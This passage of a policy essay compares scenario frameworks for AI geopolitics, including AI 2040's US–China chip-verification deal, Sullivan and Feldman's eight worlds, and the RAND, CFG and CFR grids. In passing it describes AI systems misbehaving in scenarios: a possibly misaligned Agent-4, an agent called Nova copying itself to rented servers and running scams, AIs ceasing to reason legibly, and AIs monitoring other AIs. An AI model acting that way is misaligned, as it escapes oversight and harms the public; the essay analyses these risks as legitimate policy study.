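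The race ending of *AI 2027* is Plan D on the same scale. The slowdown ending starts as Plan C, when OpenBrain gives up its two-month lead, and becomes Plan B when the President merges the companies and American cyberattacks slow DeepCent. Nobody in either ending has the will for Plan A, even though China asks for a treaty.

Barnett and Scher had already treated political will as a variable. They would build an off switch now and use it once governments were ready. Greenblatt adds advice for each level of will, even when it is very low. This helps someone at an AI company who can't influence a treaty but may be able to get some computing power for safety research.

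A single scale of political will also doesn't show whose support each plan needs. Plan A needs willing leaders in Washington and Beijing at the same time, while Plan C needs only one company's management. An official could greatly increase American support for a deal and still not get one if China refused. Estimating political will separately for each actor may therefore be better.

According to the business site Timewell, *AI 2040* gives its first choice, Plan A, only a 3 to 15 percent chance, and Plan D a 25 to 50 percent chance. Kokotajlo and his coauthors published proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September.

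### The deal in Plan A

According to the AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, on course for superintelligence in 2030. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how the deal works. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to *AI 2040*, though he is not listed as an author of *AI 2040*.

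*AI 2040* requires the American government to behave unusually well. Everyone else is meant to act believably, so China needs its own reasons to agree. Like Americans, it fears social disruption and loss of control. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be better for it than the likely result. In *AI 2027*, China wanted a pause for similar reasons, but the United States refused. The main political change between the two stories is therefore on the American side.

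Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It has three steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, and all of these are in the United States, China or places that depend on them.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest.
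3. They put the chips in licensed data centers, where each side's inspectors can check what the other side is doing.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment for the data centers doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to develop. A government that wanted to sign such a deal in 2029 should therefore pay for this work by 2027 or 2028, before it knows whether China will agree.

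Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. After that, companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts. For several years, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment and other problems in guarded data centers, while other AIs from different companies and countries monitor them. Superintelligence comes only when researchers are very confident that they can align it.

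Two other features keep any one country or company from dominating. The first is mutual vulnerability, in which each side accepts that the other can destroy its computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted AI projects to stay exposed to attack, but their critics doubted that a state could detect a dangerous project in time. Inspections would make detection much easier.

The second is research transparency. Companies have to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, though not their model weights. Outside experts can then check whether a model is safe without relying on the company that sells it. Companies also have less reason to invest in dangerous new methods, because their competitors would see the results at once. Dozens of companies around the world use the published research to catch up with the leaders.

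Bostrom worried that openness would leave the leader less time for safety. In Plan A, time for safety no longer depends on the lead, because the agreement limits everyone's speed. But the advice works only while the agreement holds. If it collapsed in 2035, dozens of companies would be close to building superintelligence, and none would have much of a lead to use for safety work.

Unequal economic growth could also upset the balance. Alexander considers a case where AI makes the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start, and the United States could easily overpower China. The two governments therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor.

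### The hidden chips

A government could use the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors can't find to build a dangerous AI in secret. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. Plan A is temporary partly because a hidden project becomes more likely to overtake the official ones the longer they wait.

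The estimate depends on algorithms as well as chips, and Plan A's openness is a disadvantage for algorithms. The group's rough guess is that about 67 percent of new algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure boundary and the public saw only edited reports, about 47 percent would still leak, mainly because researchers could leave and take ideas with them. If researchers couldn't leave the site or send anything out, about 14 percent would leak.

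The group still prefers full transparency because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than a secret project. Its main protection is to ban the most dangerous lines of research, so that there is nothing to leak. Regulators would then have to recognize a dangerous idea before anyone has fully developed it.

Model weights should be easier to protect than ideas, because the files are so large. Alexander writes that stealing them over the network would take decades. The plan suggests limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing a ten-terabyte file, the size of Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, would take a little under four months. The theft would take decades only if the models were much larger or the thief could use only a small part of the connection. Inspectors would also have time to notice the theft, since the plan calls for a public copy of all outgoing data.

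### Scale up slowly or stop?

Plan S has the same first step as Plan A, but countries then keep large-scale research switched off for longer. The choice between them depends on how long an agreement lasts, a variable the checklist leaves out.

Alexander points out that arms control agreements often fail. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. One Plan A author estimates a 35 to 40 percent risk that an AI deal would collapse or become much less effective within five years. Plan A needs about ten years, and if the risk stayed the same in the second five, the chance of either outcome over the full ten would be 58 to 64 percent.

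The same author argues that this favors Plan A over Plan S. If the deal collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have had three years of help from better AI, while those under Plan S would have gained time but done much less research. Better AI might also make the deal last longer, for example by improving the technology for checking compliance. If the deal were almost certain to hold, the two plans would be much closer in value, and Plan S might be better.

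Supporters of Plan S answer that it is much easier to carry out, because a rule against training new models is simple. Plan A requires governments to keep deciding, for years and across dozens of companies, whether the next model is safe. One mistake could be fatal, and nobody has shown that regulators can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Supporters of Plan S also doubt that AI at the level of top experts would solve alignment quickly enough to justify the danger of building it.

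The better plan therefore depends on whether governments are more likely to abandon an agreement or to misjudge a model. Plan S makes more sense for someone who expects a lasting deal and incompetent regulators, and Plan A for someone who expects a short deal and careful regulators. Neither plan looks good if the deal will be short and the regulators incompetent, which is probably the most worrying case.

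### What inspectors can't check

One critic, who considers Plan A the best published blueprint, thinks its weakest point is how leaders will behave. Inspectors can count chips and read logs, but they can't make leaders act on what they learn, and leaders may explain away evidence of danger.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee has a memo warning that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and the public has read about it in the newspaper, but six members still vote to continue. Transparency would improve the debate, because independent researchers could test Agent-4 and the company would find it harder to call the evidence inconclusive. But the public in the scenario already wants to stop, and the committee ignores it. A rule agreed in advance, such as an automatic halt when a model fails certain tests, would make it harder for leaders to justify continuing, though someone would still have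 to obey it.

Other critics question whether a deal is politically feasible. A reader of Astral Codex Ten compares it to Richard Nixon's opening to China and doubts that any American president could win enough support from both parties within three or four years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement finds a deal plausible only if leaders already believe in a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* leaves the AI companies in private hands, but this reader argues that a government with such leaders would probably take them over, since it has the legal power to do so and many voters dislike the companies.

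This second objection is serious because the slowdown in *AI 2027* depends on the government merging the American companies. A takeover could make a deal easier, because there would be fewer parties to inspect, or harder, because China might see a state project as a bid for dominance. It would also undo much of Plan A's protection against concentrated power, which relies on having many independent companies.

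Alexander's readers also complain that the plans offer little if self-improvement stalls. If AI became good enough to replace many workers and then improved only slowly for 20 years, governments would face unemployment and struggles over wealth without the rapid growth that pays for Plan A's solutions. A stalled AI industry could not fund anything like the yearly payments the government gives each citizen in the scenario, which rise from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices.

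Alexander accepts that the plan is for a world where powerful AI is close. If AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he writes, then he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. But the plan could matter even if he is wrong, because AI could be extremely disruptive without becoming superintelligent, and a government that had used up its political capital on an unnecessary deal with China would be less able to respond. Inspections and chip tracking might still be useful against terrorists, but there would be less reason to limit research or publish every company's algorithms.

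### Grades

The grades for *AI 2040* cover Plan A and the comparison with the other plans. The last row contains the variable that the debate over Plan S adds.

| Variable | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Fixed: two months at the vote | Fixed: too short to rely on |
| Takeoff speed | Fixed: about a year | Fixed: fast unless governments limit it |
| Offense–defense balance | Fixed: defenses fail | Fixed: each side can destroy the other's computing power |
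| Timelines | Fixed: AGI in 2027 | Fixed: superintelligence in 2030 without a deal |
| Alignment difficulty | Fixed: solvable in months with care | Fixed: solvable in about ten years |
| Number of near-peer developers | Fixed: one serious rival | Fixed: dozens, as a result of the deal |
| Ease of copying or theft | Fixed: China steals one model | Fixed: ideas leak, weights mostly don't |
| Verification capacity | Mentioned | Fixed: inspectors find 98.5 percent of chips |
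| The rival's intentions | Fixed: China races but wants a pause | Fixed: each side may cheat |
| The leader's trustworthiness | Fixed: nobody on the committee seizes power | Fixed: nobody should have a monopoly |
| Warning shots | Fixed: a leaked memo | Fixed: alarming models persuade Washington |
| Public consent | Mentioned: the public objects in both endings | Mentioned |
| Government control over developers | Fixed: a joint committee | Fixed: private companies under joint rules |
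| Allies and third countries | Mentioned | Mentioned, as observers |
| Capital and energy | Fixed: America has far more chips | Fixed: few companies can make the chips |
| Economic disruption | Mentioned | Mentioned, with a payment to citizens |
| Political will | Axis: the 6–4 vote | Axis: it separates most of the plans |
| AI systems as actors | Fixed: they have goals of their own | Fixed: people can contain them until they are aligned |
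| How long a deal lasts | Absent | Axis: a lasting deal favors a shutdown |

The grade for warning shots in *AI 2027* is generous, because the memo describes suspicious behavior before anyone has been hurt. Public consent could count as an axis, since public pressure helps produce the vote to slow down, but the same pressure fails in the other ending.

The last grade for *AI 2040* depends partly on its arguments outside the story. In the story, the deal survives until 2040. The grade for AI systems as actors also covers a large transfer of power. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and attempted coups, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. Neither scenario has a branch in which the public is asked to approve such a transfer and refuses.

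## Foreign-policy scenario grids of 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* follow a few possible futures in detail. Foreign-policy writers more often use a small grid, with an axis for each of two or three uncertainties. A grid covers more futures than a single story, but its authors have to choose which uncertainties get an axis.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The grid with the most detailed policy advice appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Jake Sullivan was the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, had built AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions:

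- **Will AI reach superintelligence?** The alternative is AI that stops improving for a long time and remains uneven, for example excellent at coding but poor at judgment.
- **Are breakthroughs hard to copy?** Copying is easy if rivals can steal model weights, imitate a model from its answers or train well on older chips. It is hard if the best AI also depends on hardware, data and expertise that a thief can't take.
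- **Is China racing to the frontier?** It may instead concentrate on using existing AI and plan to imitate American advances later.

The answers combine into eight worlds:

| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a crash project and tighten export controls |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Develop AI at a measured pace and earn other countries' trust |
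| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier and strengthen defenses |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defenses |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Invest for the long term and spread American AI early |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Focus on safety and on sharing the gains |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Make spreading American AI a core aim of foreign policy |
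| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied AI the world's default |

Starting in World One and changing one answer at a time shows the effect of each question most clearly. In World One, Washington might need a new Manhattan Project and emergency powers over industry. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. It might also seek a deal with Beijing to limit development, since both would fear losing control of superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman expect such a deal to be fragile, because it would be hard to verify and either side could gain by cheating.

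If China is not racing, the United States is in World Two and can slow down on its own while safety research catches up. Its main difficulty is then that other countries would doubt Washington could be trusted with so much power.

If China is racing but copying is easy, the United States is in World Three. A single national project has little value there, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases becomes more important than secrecy. A deal with China is still hard to enforce but more likely than in World One, since both countries would worry about terrorists and rogue states getting the technology.

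If superintelligence is out of reach but the other two answers stay the same, the United States is in World Five. Research still matters but is not an emergency. The main danger is people misusing AI rather than losing control of it, and the country that puts AI to use fastest gains the most.

The advice on export controls varies the most from world to world. In World One, the controls should be as strict as possible. In World Three, their value depends on why copying is easy. If China has developed good chips of its own, they are nearly useless, but if it relies on theft or imitation, they can still delay its progress. In World Seven, they could backfire by slowing the spread of American systems, and Washington might do better to publish safe versions of important models. Two officials who agree on the right policy for every world may therefore still disagree about chip controls because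 they disagree about which world they are in.

### Using the grid, and adding to it

Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to test each policy against the world they think most likely, then check how it would do in the most dangerous worlds and whether they could reverse it. Intelligence agencies would watch for changes along the three axes, such as a shift in Chinese investment, and update the odds of each world.

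The odds of each world are hard to set because the answers affect one another. If a planner considers both answers to each question equally likely and treats the answers as independent, each world has a 12.5 percent chance. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence. If there is an 80 percent chance that China races whenever superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, World One rises to 20 percent and World Two falls to 5 percent. The reassuring advice for World Two would then rarely apply, and when it did, it might not apply for long.

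Sullivan and Feldman write that "more axes could be added" and accept that each axis could be a spectrum. They also suggest that once superintelligence looks achievable, planners could stop asking whether it will arrive and ask instead whether it will be beneficial or dangerous.

This would keep the grid small, but the new question may come too late. A crash project in World One would have to start well before anyone could be sure it would succeed, and a country that has started racing may find it very hard to return to cooperation, as Martin and colleagues argued. If superintelligence is likely to be dangerous, Washington needs to know before deciding whether to start the project.

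### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, sort RAND's eight futures by how centralized AGI development is and by who gains power as a result:

| | The United States gains | Its rivals gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
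| **One leading developer** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Each row contains all four outcomes, so a government can't predict what will happen just from how centralized development is. The outcome depends on the other assumptions in each story. For example, several actors have AGI in both Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier. In Cold War 2, it is so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and the United States and China end up roughly equal. In The Wild Frontier, it is cheap, so criminals and political radicals can use it too, and every government loses power.

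The two futures in which the United States gains differ in their offense–defense balance. In the coalition scenario, AI favors neither offense nor defense, so the democracies can use it widely. In The New '90s, AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of development. Foreign developers in this scenario are more than a year behind.

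Authoritarian Advantage depends on the assumption that AGI suits dictatorships better than democracies, which the other frameworks rarely consider. Dictators often get bad information because their subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth, and a loyal, honest AI adviser would solve this. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China believes it is falling permanently behind and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues note that China's belief could cause a war even if AGI turned out to be less powerful than expected.

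Early versions of the report's scenarios were tested in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical experts. The report selects scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and it doesn't recommend specific policies for each one. That makes it less useful than Sullivan and Feldman's essay to an official who wants a plan. But it states the assumptions behind each scenario, so an official can watch for signs that an assumption is failing.

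### From 25 parameters to two

*The future of AI* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios, each with two endings, and sorts the scenarios by two variables. The first is whether progress is rapid, because AI automates research, or gradual. The second is whether a single actor dominates development or several compete.

CFG started with 25 parameters that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions in AI. It then looked for the ones that were most independent of one another. It set aside "upstream" factors, which matter mainly through their effect on other parameters, such as a global economic crisis. It also set aside "downstream" factors, such as job loss, which mostly follow from what AI can do. Nine core parameters remained, each with a yes-or-no answer:

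- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks.
- AI can make AI research at least three times faster.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse.
- Alignment methods work even when people can no longer judge an AI's answers.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download the weights of a very powerful model.
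- The American and Chinese governments both have huge projects to win the race.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

The nine parameters allow 512 combinations. CFG used morphological analysis to remove those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it revised with help from 20 outside experts. Two of the parameters, faster AI research and a clear front-runner, roughly match CFG's two headline variables.

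Some of the removals are debatable. CFG ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not treat slower progress as a security emergency. Sullivan and Feldman, however, plan for a race without superintelligence in World Five. CFG also left out the case where powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. But an official deciding whether to restrict open models needs to compare that case with the one where large-scale misuse happens.

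The two headline variables also leave out some of the most important differences between the stories. In the Diplomacy scenario, governments cooperate after a dangerous AI incident. Its two endings differ mainly in alignment and trust, neither of which is a headline variable. In one, researchers learn to detect when an AI is being deceptive, and countries agree to license advanced systems. In the other, AI systems stop reasoning in language people can read, alignment falls behind, and cooperation stalls.

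### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

In its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts where the world will be in 2035 on a grid with two main scales. The first is the number of actors able to build frontier AI (the most advanced AI of the time), from two or three to dozens. The second is how far major countries share rules, from common, enforced rules for all of them to a separate set in each.

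| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Few frontier developers** | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| **Dozens of frontier developers** | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses from April 30 to June 16, 2026. More than 80 percent of respondents expected the world to fall in one of the low-coherence boxes. Forty-six percent expected capability to stay concentrated, and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent chose a score near the middle.

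In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest a reason for the split. Some experts probably expect better AI to keep requiring more computing power, which few can afford, while others expect new methods or chips to make frontier AI cheap. This disagreement is close to Sullivan and Feldman's question about copying, and judging by the survey, experts are far from agreeing on the answer.

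The sample limits what the survey can show. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and from partner institutes abroad. Of the about 232 people who gave details about themselves, 84 percent were in North America. Only 3 percent, about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific, although China's choices will affect both axes.

Respondents aged 65 or older were also much less likely to expect concentration. Only 32 percent of the 95 people in that group did, compared with about 57 percent of the 129 aged 35 to 64. Without the oldest group, a majority of respondents would have expected concentration.

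CFR also asked how seven possible events would change these forecasts. More than 60 percent thought that concentration would increase if a government nationalized a leading AI laboratory. More than 65 percent thought capability would spread if a developer openly released a frontier model, or if countries in the Global South pooled their computing power. Four other events had these expected effects on the two axes:

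| Event | Frontier capability | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
| Conflict between the United States and China | 53% expect concentration | 53% expect fragmentation |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expect little effect | 44% expect more coherence, 35% little effect |

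An accident would therefore move many respondents' forecasts toward Regulated Bipolarity, while a conflict would move them toward Contested Hegemony. But an accident may produce rules that nobody follows. In RAND's Corked Bottle, an AI failure leads to a treaty that both the United States and China secretly evade. This would not meet CFR's definition of coherent governance, which requires countries to obey the rules as well as sign them.

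### One world on four grids

Placing a single future, taken from CFG's Diplomacy scenario, on all four grids shows how little they have in common. In late 2027, an American AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through online scams, before its developer and the US military's cyber command shut it down. The public is alarmed. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but neither trusts the other enough to stop developing them internally.

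| Grid | Position of this world |
|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | World One if copying is hard, World Three if it is easy |
| Pavel and colleagues | Several developers, closest to The Corked Bottle |
| CFG | Fast progress, several competing developers |
| CFR | Few developers, with governance between coherent and fragmented |

A world that counts as having "several" developers on two of the grids counts as having "few" on another. Pavel and colleagues treat a close race between the United States and China as decentralized because no single actor leads, while CFR treats a world with two or three developers as highly concentrated. A reader comparing the grids by their labels could easily conclude that they describe opposite worlds.

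Centralization is the only axis that three of the grids share, though they divide centralized from decentralized at different points. Sullivan and Feldman's grid instead has an axis for copying, which is one cause of centralization. Their superintelligence axis overlaps with CFG's speed axis. Only Sullivan and Feldman's grid has an axis for whether China is racing, and only CFR's has one for governance, although both variables are among CFG's nine core parameters.

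The grids also highlight different problems. For Sullivan and Feldman, the main question is how hard the United States should race while it pursues the deal. The RAND scenario gives a reason to watch for evasion, since a sudden scientific breakthrough or burst of economic growth might reveal a secret project. On CFR's governance axis, the agreement is limited because the rest of the world has not joined. CFG's two endings show that such a deal may not last if alignment research fails.

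### Alignment, trust and consent

Three checklist variables matter in nearly all of these futures, but the grids rarely use them as axes. In the table, "background" covers the grades "fixed" and "mentioned".

| Variable | Sullivan and Feldman | Pavel and colleagues | CFG | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | Background | Axis, through the scenarios' assumptions | Axis, as a core parameter | Absent |
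| The leader's trustworthiness | Background | Background | Background | Background |
| Public consent | Background | Background | Background | Background |

Sullivan and Feldman recognize the danger of losing control of superintelligence, but their advice doesn't depend on how likely that is. In the RAND report, the futures also depend on alignment, though it isn't one of the two named axes. The coalition of democracies succeeds only if developers can make AGI reliable, and The AGI Coup happens only if they can't. CFR's questionnaire covers autonomous weapons without enough human control, but not how hard it is to align AI in general. By contrast, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists large-scale misalignment as one of five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China.

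The leading country's trustworthiness matters most in Sullivan and Feldman's World Two, where the United States is alone at the AI frontier. They want it to build a democratic order that other countries will trust, but they don't consider what those countries should do if the United States proves untrustworthy.

The leader could also be a company. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares more than $109 billion in private American AI investment in 2024 with about $3.3 billion in federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025. Segal warns that a laboratory with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. The American government and its companies already disagree about who should decide how AI is used. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk,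 even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In CFG's Silicon Blackmail ending, a few companies become too powerful for Europe to resist, but the scenario attributes this to concentration. None of the grids compares a restrained leader with an equally powerful unrestrained one.

CFG considered a parameter for severe public backlash, in which more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress completely. It left this out as an upstream factor that would mainly make a halt or a treaty more likely. But in its Diplomacy scenario, public anger is one of the main reasons governments act. Pavel and colleagues mention public consultation mostly as something that could slow democracies down. Sullivan and Feldman write that domestic political support has to keep pace with AI's abilities, but they give no advice for a World One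 in which voters reject the crash project.

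## Comparing the frameworks: what was added, what is still missing and when it matters

Other frameworks besides Sullivan and Feldman's also give public consent no effect on their advice. The table below classifies each variable in ten frameworks, from the 2013 race model to *AI 2040*, as an axis (A), fixed (F), mentioned (M) or absent (dash). The last column counts the frameworks in which the variable is an axis.

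| Variable | Armstrong and colleagues | Bostrom | Dafoe | Aschenbrenner | Martin and colleagues | Katzke and Futerman | Hendrycks and colleagues | *AI 2027* | Anthropic | *AI 2040* | Axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead size | A | A | M | A | F | A | A | F | A | F | 6 |
| Takeoff speed | F | A | A | F | A | F | F | F | F | F | 3 |
| Offense–defense balance | – | M | A | F | A | F | A | F | M | F | 3 |
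| Timelines | – | A | A | F | A | M | F | F | F | F | 3 |
| Alignment difficulty | F | F | A | F | A | F | M | F | – | F | 2 |
| Number of near-peer developers | A | A | M | F | M | F | F | F | F | F | 2 |
| Ease of copying or theft | – | A | M | A | A | A | F | F | A | F | 5 |
| Verification capacity | – | A | A | F | A | A | A | M | – | F | 5 |
| The rival's intentions | A | A | A | F | A | F | A | F | F | F | 5 |
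| The leader's trustworthiness | – | A | M | F | A | F | F | F | F | F | 2 |
| Warning shots | – | M | M | M | A | – | – | F | – | F | 1 |
| Public consent | – | M | M | – | M | M | – | M | – | M | 0 |
| Government control over developers | – | A | M | A | M | F | M | F | M | F | 2 |
| Allies and third countries | – | M | M | F | M | M | M | M | A | M | 1 |
| Capital and energy | – | A | M | F | M | F | F | F | A | F | 2 |
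| Economic disruption | – | M | M | M | M | – | M | M | M | M | 0 |
| Political will | – | M | A | F | M | M | F | A | A | A | 4 |
| AI systems as actors | – | F | M | M | M | M | M | F | – | F | 0 |
| **Number of axes** | 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 46 |

The grades for Martin and colleagues are those of their text, not their chart.

Lead size is the most common axis, followed by ease of copying, verification capacity and the rival's intentions. All four concern the contest between the leader and its rivals. None of the ten frameworks has an axis for public consent, economic disruption or AI systems as actors.

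Takeoff speed and the rival's intentions are the only variables that affect the advice or outcome in every framework. But seven of the ten assume a single takeoff speed, usually a fast one, so someone who expects AI to improve slowly will find little guidance in them.

The frameworks outside the table tend to vary similar things. Sullivan and Feldman vary copying, the rival's intentions and whether superintelligence is possible. The RAND and CFR grids vary the number of developers. Barnett and Scher mainly vary government control and political will.

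### When each variable arrived

One hypothesis is that authors had named most of the variables by 2018, while the number that change a framework's advice has stayed between one and four. The first half is easily true for this checklist, since Bostrom touched on all 18 of its variables in 2014.

| First named | First an axis | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2013, Armstrong and colleagues | Lead size; number of near-peer developers; the rival's intentions |
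| 2013 | 2014, Bostrom | Takeoff speed |
| 2014 | 2014, Bostrom | Timelines; ease of copying or theft; verification capacity; the leader's trustworthiness; government control over developers; capital and energy |
| 2013 | 2018, Dafoe | Alignment difficulty |
| 2014 | 2018, Dafoe | Offense–defense balance; political will |
| 2014 | 2024, Martin and colleagues | Warning shots |
| 2014 | 2026, Anthropic | Allies and third countries |
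| 2014 | Not yet | Public consent; economic disruption; AI systems as actors |

These dates apply to the ten frameworks, but many of the ideas are older. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

The checklist also flatters the early authors, because its labels are broad enough to fit a passing remark in a long book. Twelve variables from the frameworks have no row of their own:

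- what competing teams know about one another, and how much skill counts against cutting corners (Armstrong and colleagues)
- the order in which dangerous technologies arrive (Bostrom)
- how hard it is to change strategy, whether regulators would write rules that address the real risks, and whether large institutions can solve a scientific problem that gives them no clear feedback (Martin and colleagues)
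- visibility, vulnerability, credibility and escalation control (Hendrycks and colleagues)
- how long a deal lasts (*AI 2040*)
- how far countries share rules (CFR)

Nine of the twelve date from 2024 or later. If they count, authors had still named 21 of 30 variables by 2018, but the later additions are important. For example, the whole dispute over deterrence by sabotage depends on visibility and vulnerability.

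The second half of the hypothesis is less well supported. Six of the ten frameworks have between one and four axes, but Bostrom's has ten, Martin and colleagues' nine, Dafoe's seven and Anthropic's five. The number hasn't stayed level either. The three works up to 2018 average 6.7 axes, and the seven later ones average 3.7. These averages don't establish a trend, though, because one of the three early works is a book and another is a research agenda.

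The narrower claim that a single recommendation usually depends on one to four variables holds up better. Bostrom's ten axes are spread across several recommendations, such as whether to speed up chip development and whether to develop brain emulation first. But this claim has exceptions too. Dafoe's prediction about when states will cooperate has six conditions, and CFG kept nine parameters before sorting its scenarios by two. The claim is also hard to disprove, because anyone can dismiss an inconvenient variable as not central to the recommendation.

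### What the frameworks leave out

A variable counts as omitted if a framework leaves it out completely, or discusses it but nothing else in the framework depends on it. The omissions below are ordered by how many of the ten frameworks make them.

Public consent has no effect in any of the ten frameworks, and four never mention it. The most likely reason is that the frameworks are written for people who can carry out their advice. *Framing AI strategy*, an essay on method, lists these people as AI laboratories, states (particularly America), standard-setting bodies, suppliers of computing power, and the communities already concerned about AI risk, but does not include voters. The difficulty of measuring consent is a weaker explanation, since pollsters regularly ask about AI.

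Economic disruption also has no effect in any of the ten frameworks, although only two leave it out completely. Authors tend to assume that it follows from what AI can do, which is why CFG set job loss aside. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that retraining and existing safety nets may fail if AI displaces workers in many industries at once, but they keep this separate from their advice on deterrence. Another part of their paper suggests a closer connection. They argue that as companies and armies come to rely on AI, switching it off does more and more damage, until a shutdown would take away people's livelihoods. This is a problem for the off switch that Barnett and Scher propose, because a halt could become impossible if dependence grows faster than political will. A halt that stopped only new training would do less damage, because existing systems could keep running.

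Allies and third countries have no effect in eight frameworks, probably because most of the authors live in the United States or Britain and write for Washington. Anthropic makes this variable an axis because it sees other countries as places where American and Chinese AI compete for users. But other frameworks also depend on these countries. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and reroutes them to China. They want more enforcement officers to visit sites in person, which works only if the host government lets them in.

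Warning shots have no effect in seven frameworks, mainly because they are hard to predict. Martin and colleagues separate two questions that other authors often merge: whether dangerous AI would cause visible accidents before a catastrophe, and whether such accidents would persuade anyone to slow down. The first depends on how alignment fails, which nobody knows in advance. The second depends on politics, and governments have a long record of responding to accidents involving other technologies.

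AI systems as actors also have no effect in seven frameworks. Measurement is again a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be certain whether AI is conscious, and they advise postponing decisions about AI rights. They point out that people can copy an AI in seconds, so AIs with votes could quickly outnumber humans. Postponing those decisions is reasonable when the question is what people owe AI, but AI systems don't have to be conscious to bargain or pursue their own goals. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people could lose control of AI systems. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei is inconsistent, because when he turns to China he assumes that the same systems will stay obedient to the state that built them.

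The leader's trustworthiness is a less obvious omission, because eight of the ten frameworks take it into account. But six of them assume a single answer, and their answers conflict. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic expect democratic institutions to restrain the winner, while Katzke and Futerman expect victory to corrupt it. An author's position matters a great deal here, because a company that hopes to lead has little reason to ask whether it should. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) puts this question to Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down while his own company is winning.

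Even lead size, the most common axis, combines several variables. Bauschard points out that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. He would measure a lead by what one side can do to the other, such as launching cyberattacks that the other can't detect or recover from, and by whether the advantage outlasts the next model release. In a book that Gardels reviews in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher had already asked how much inferiority would matter in a crisis.

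### What Chinese authors add

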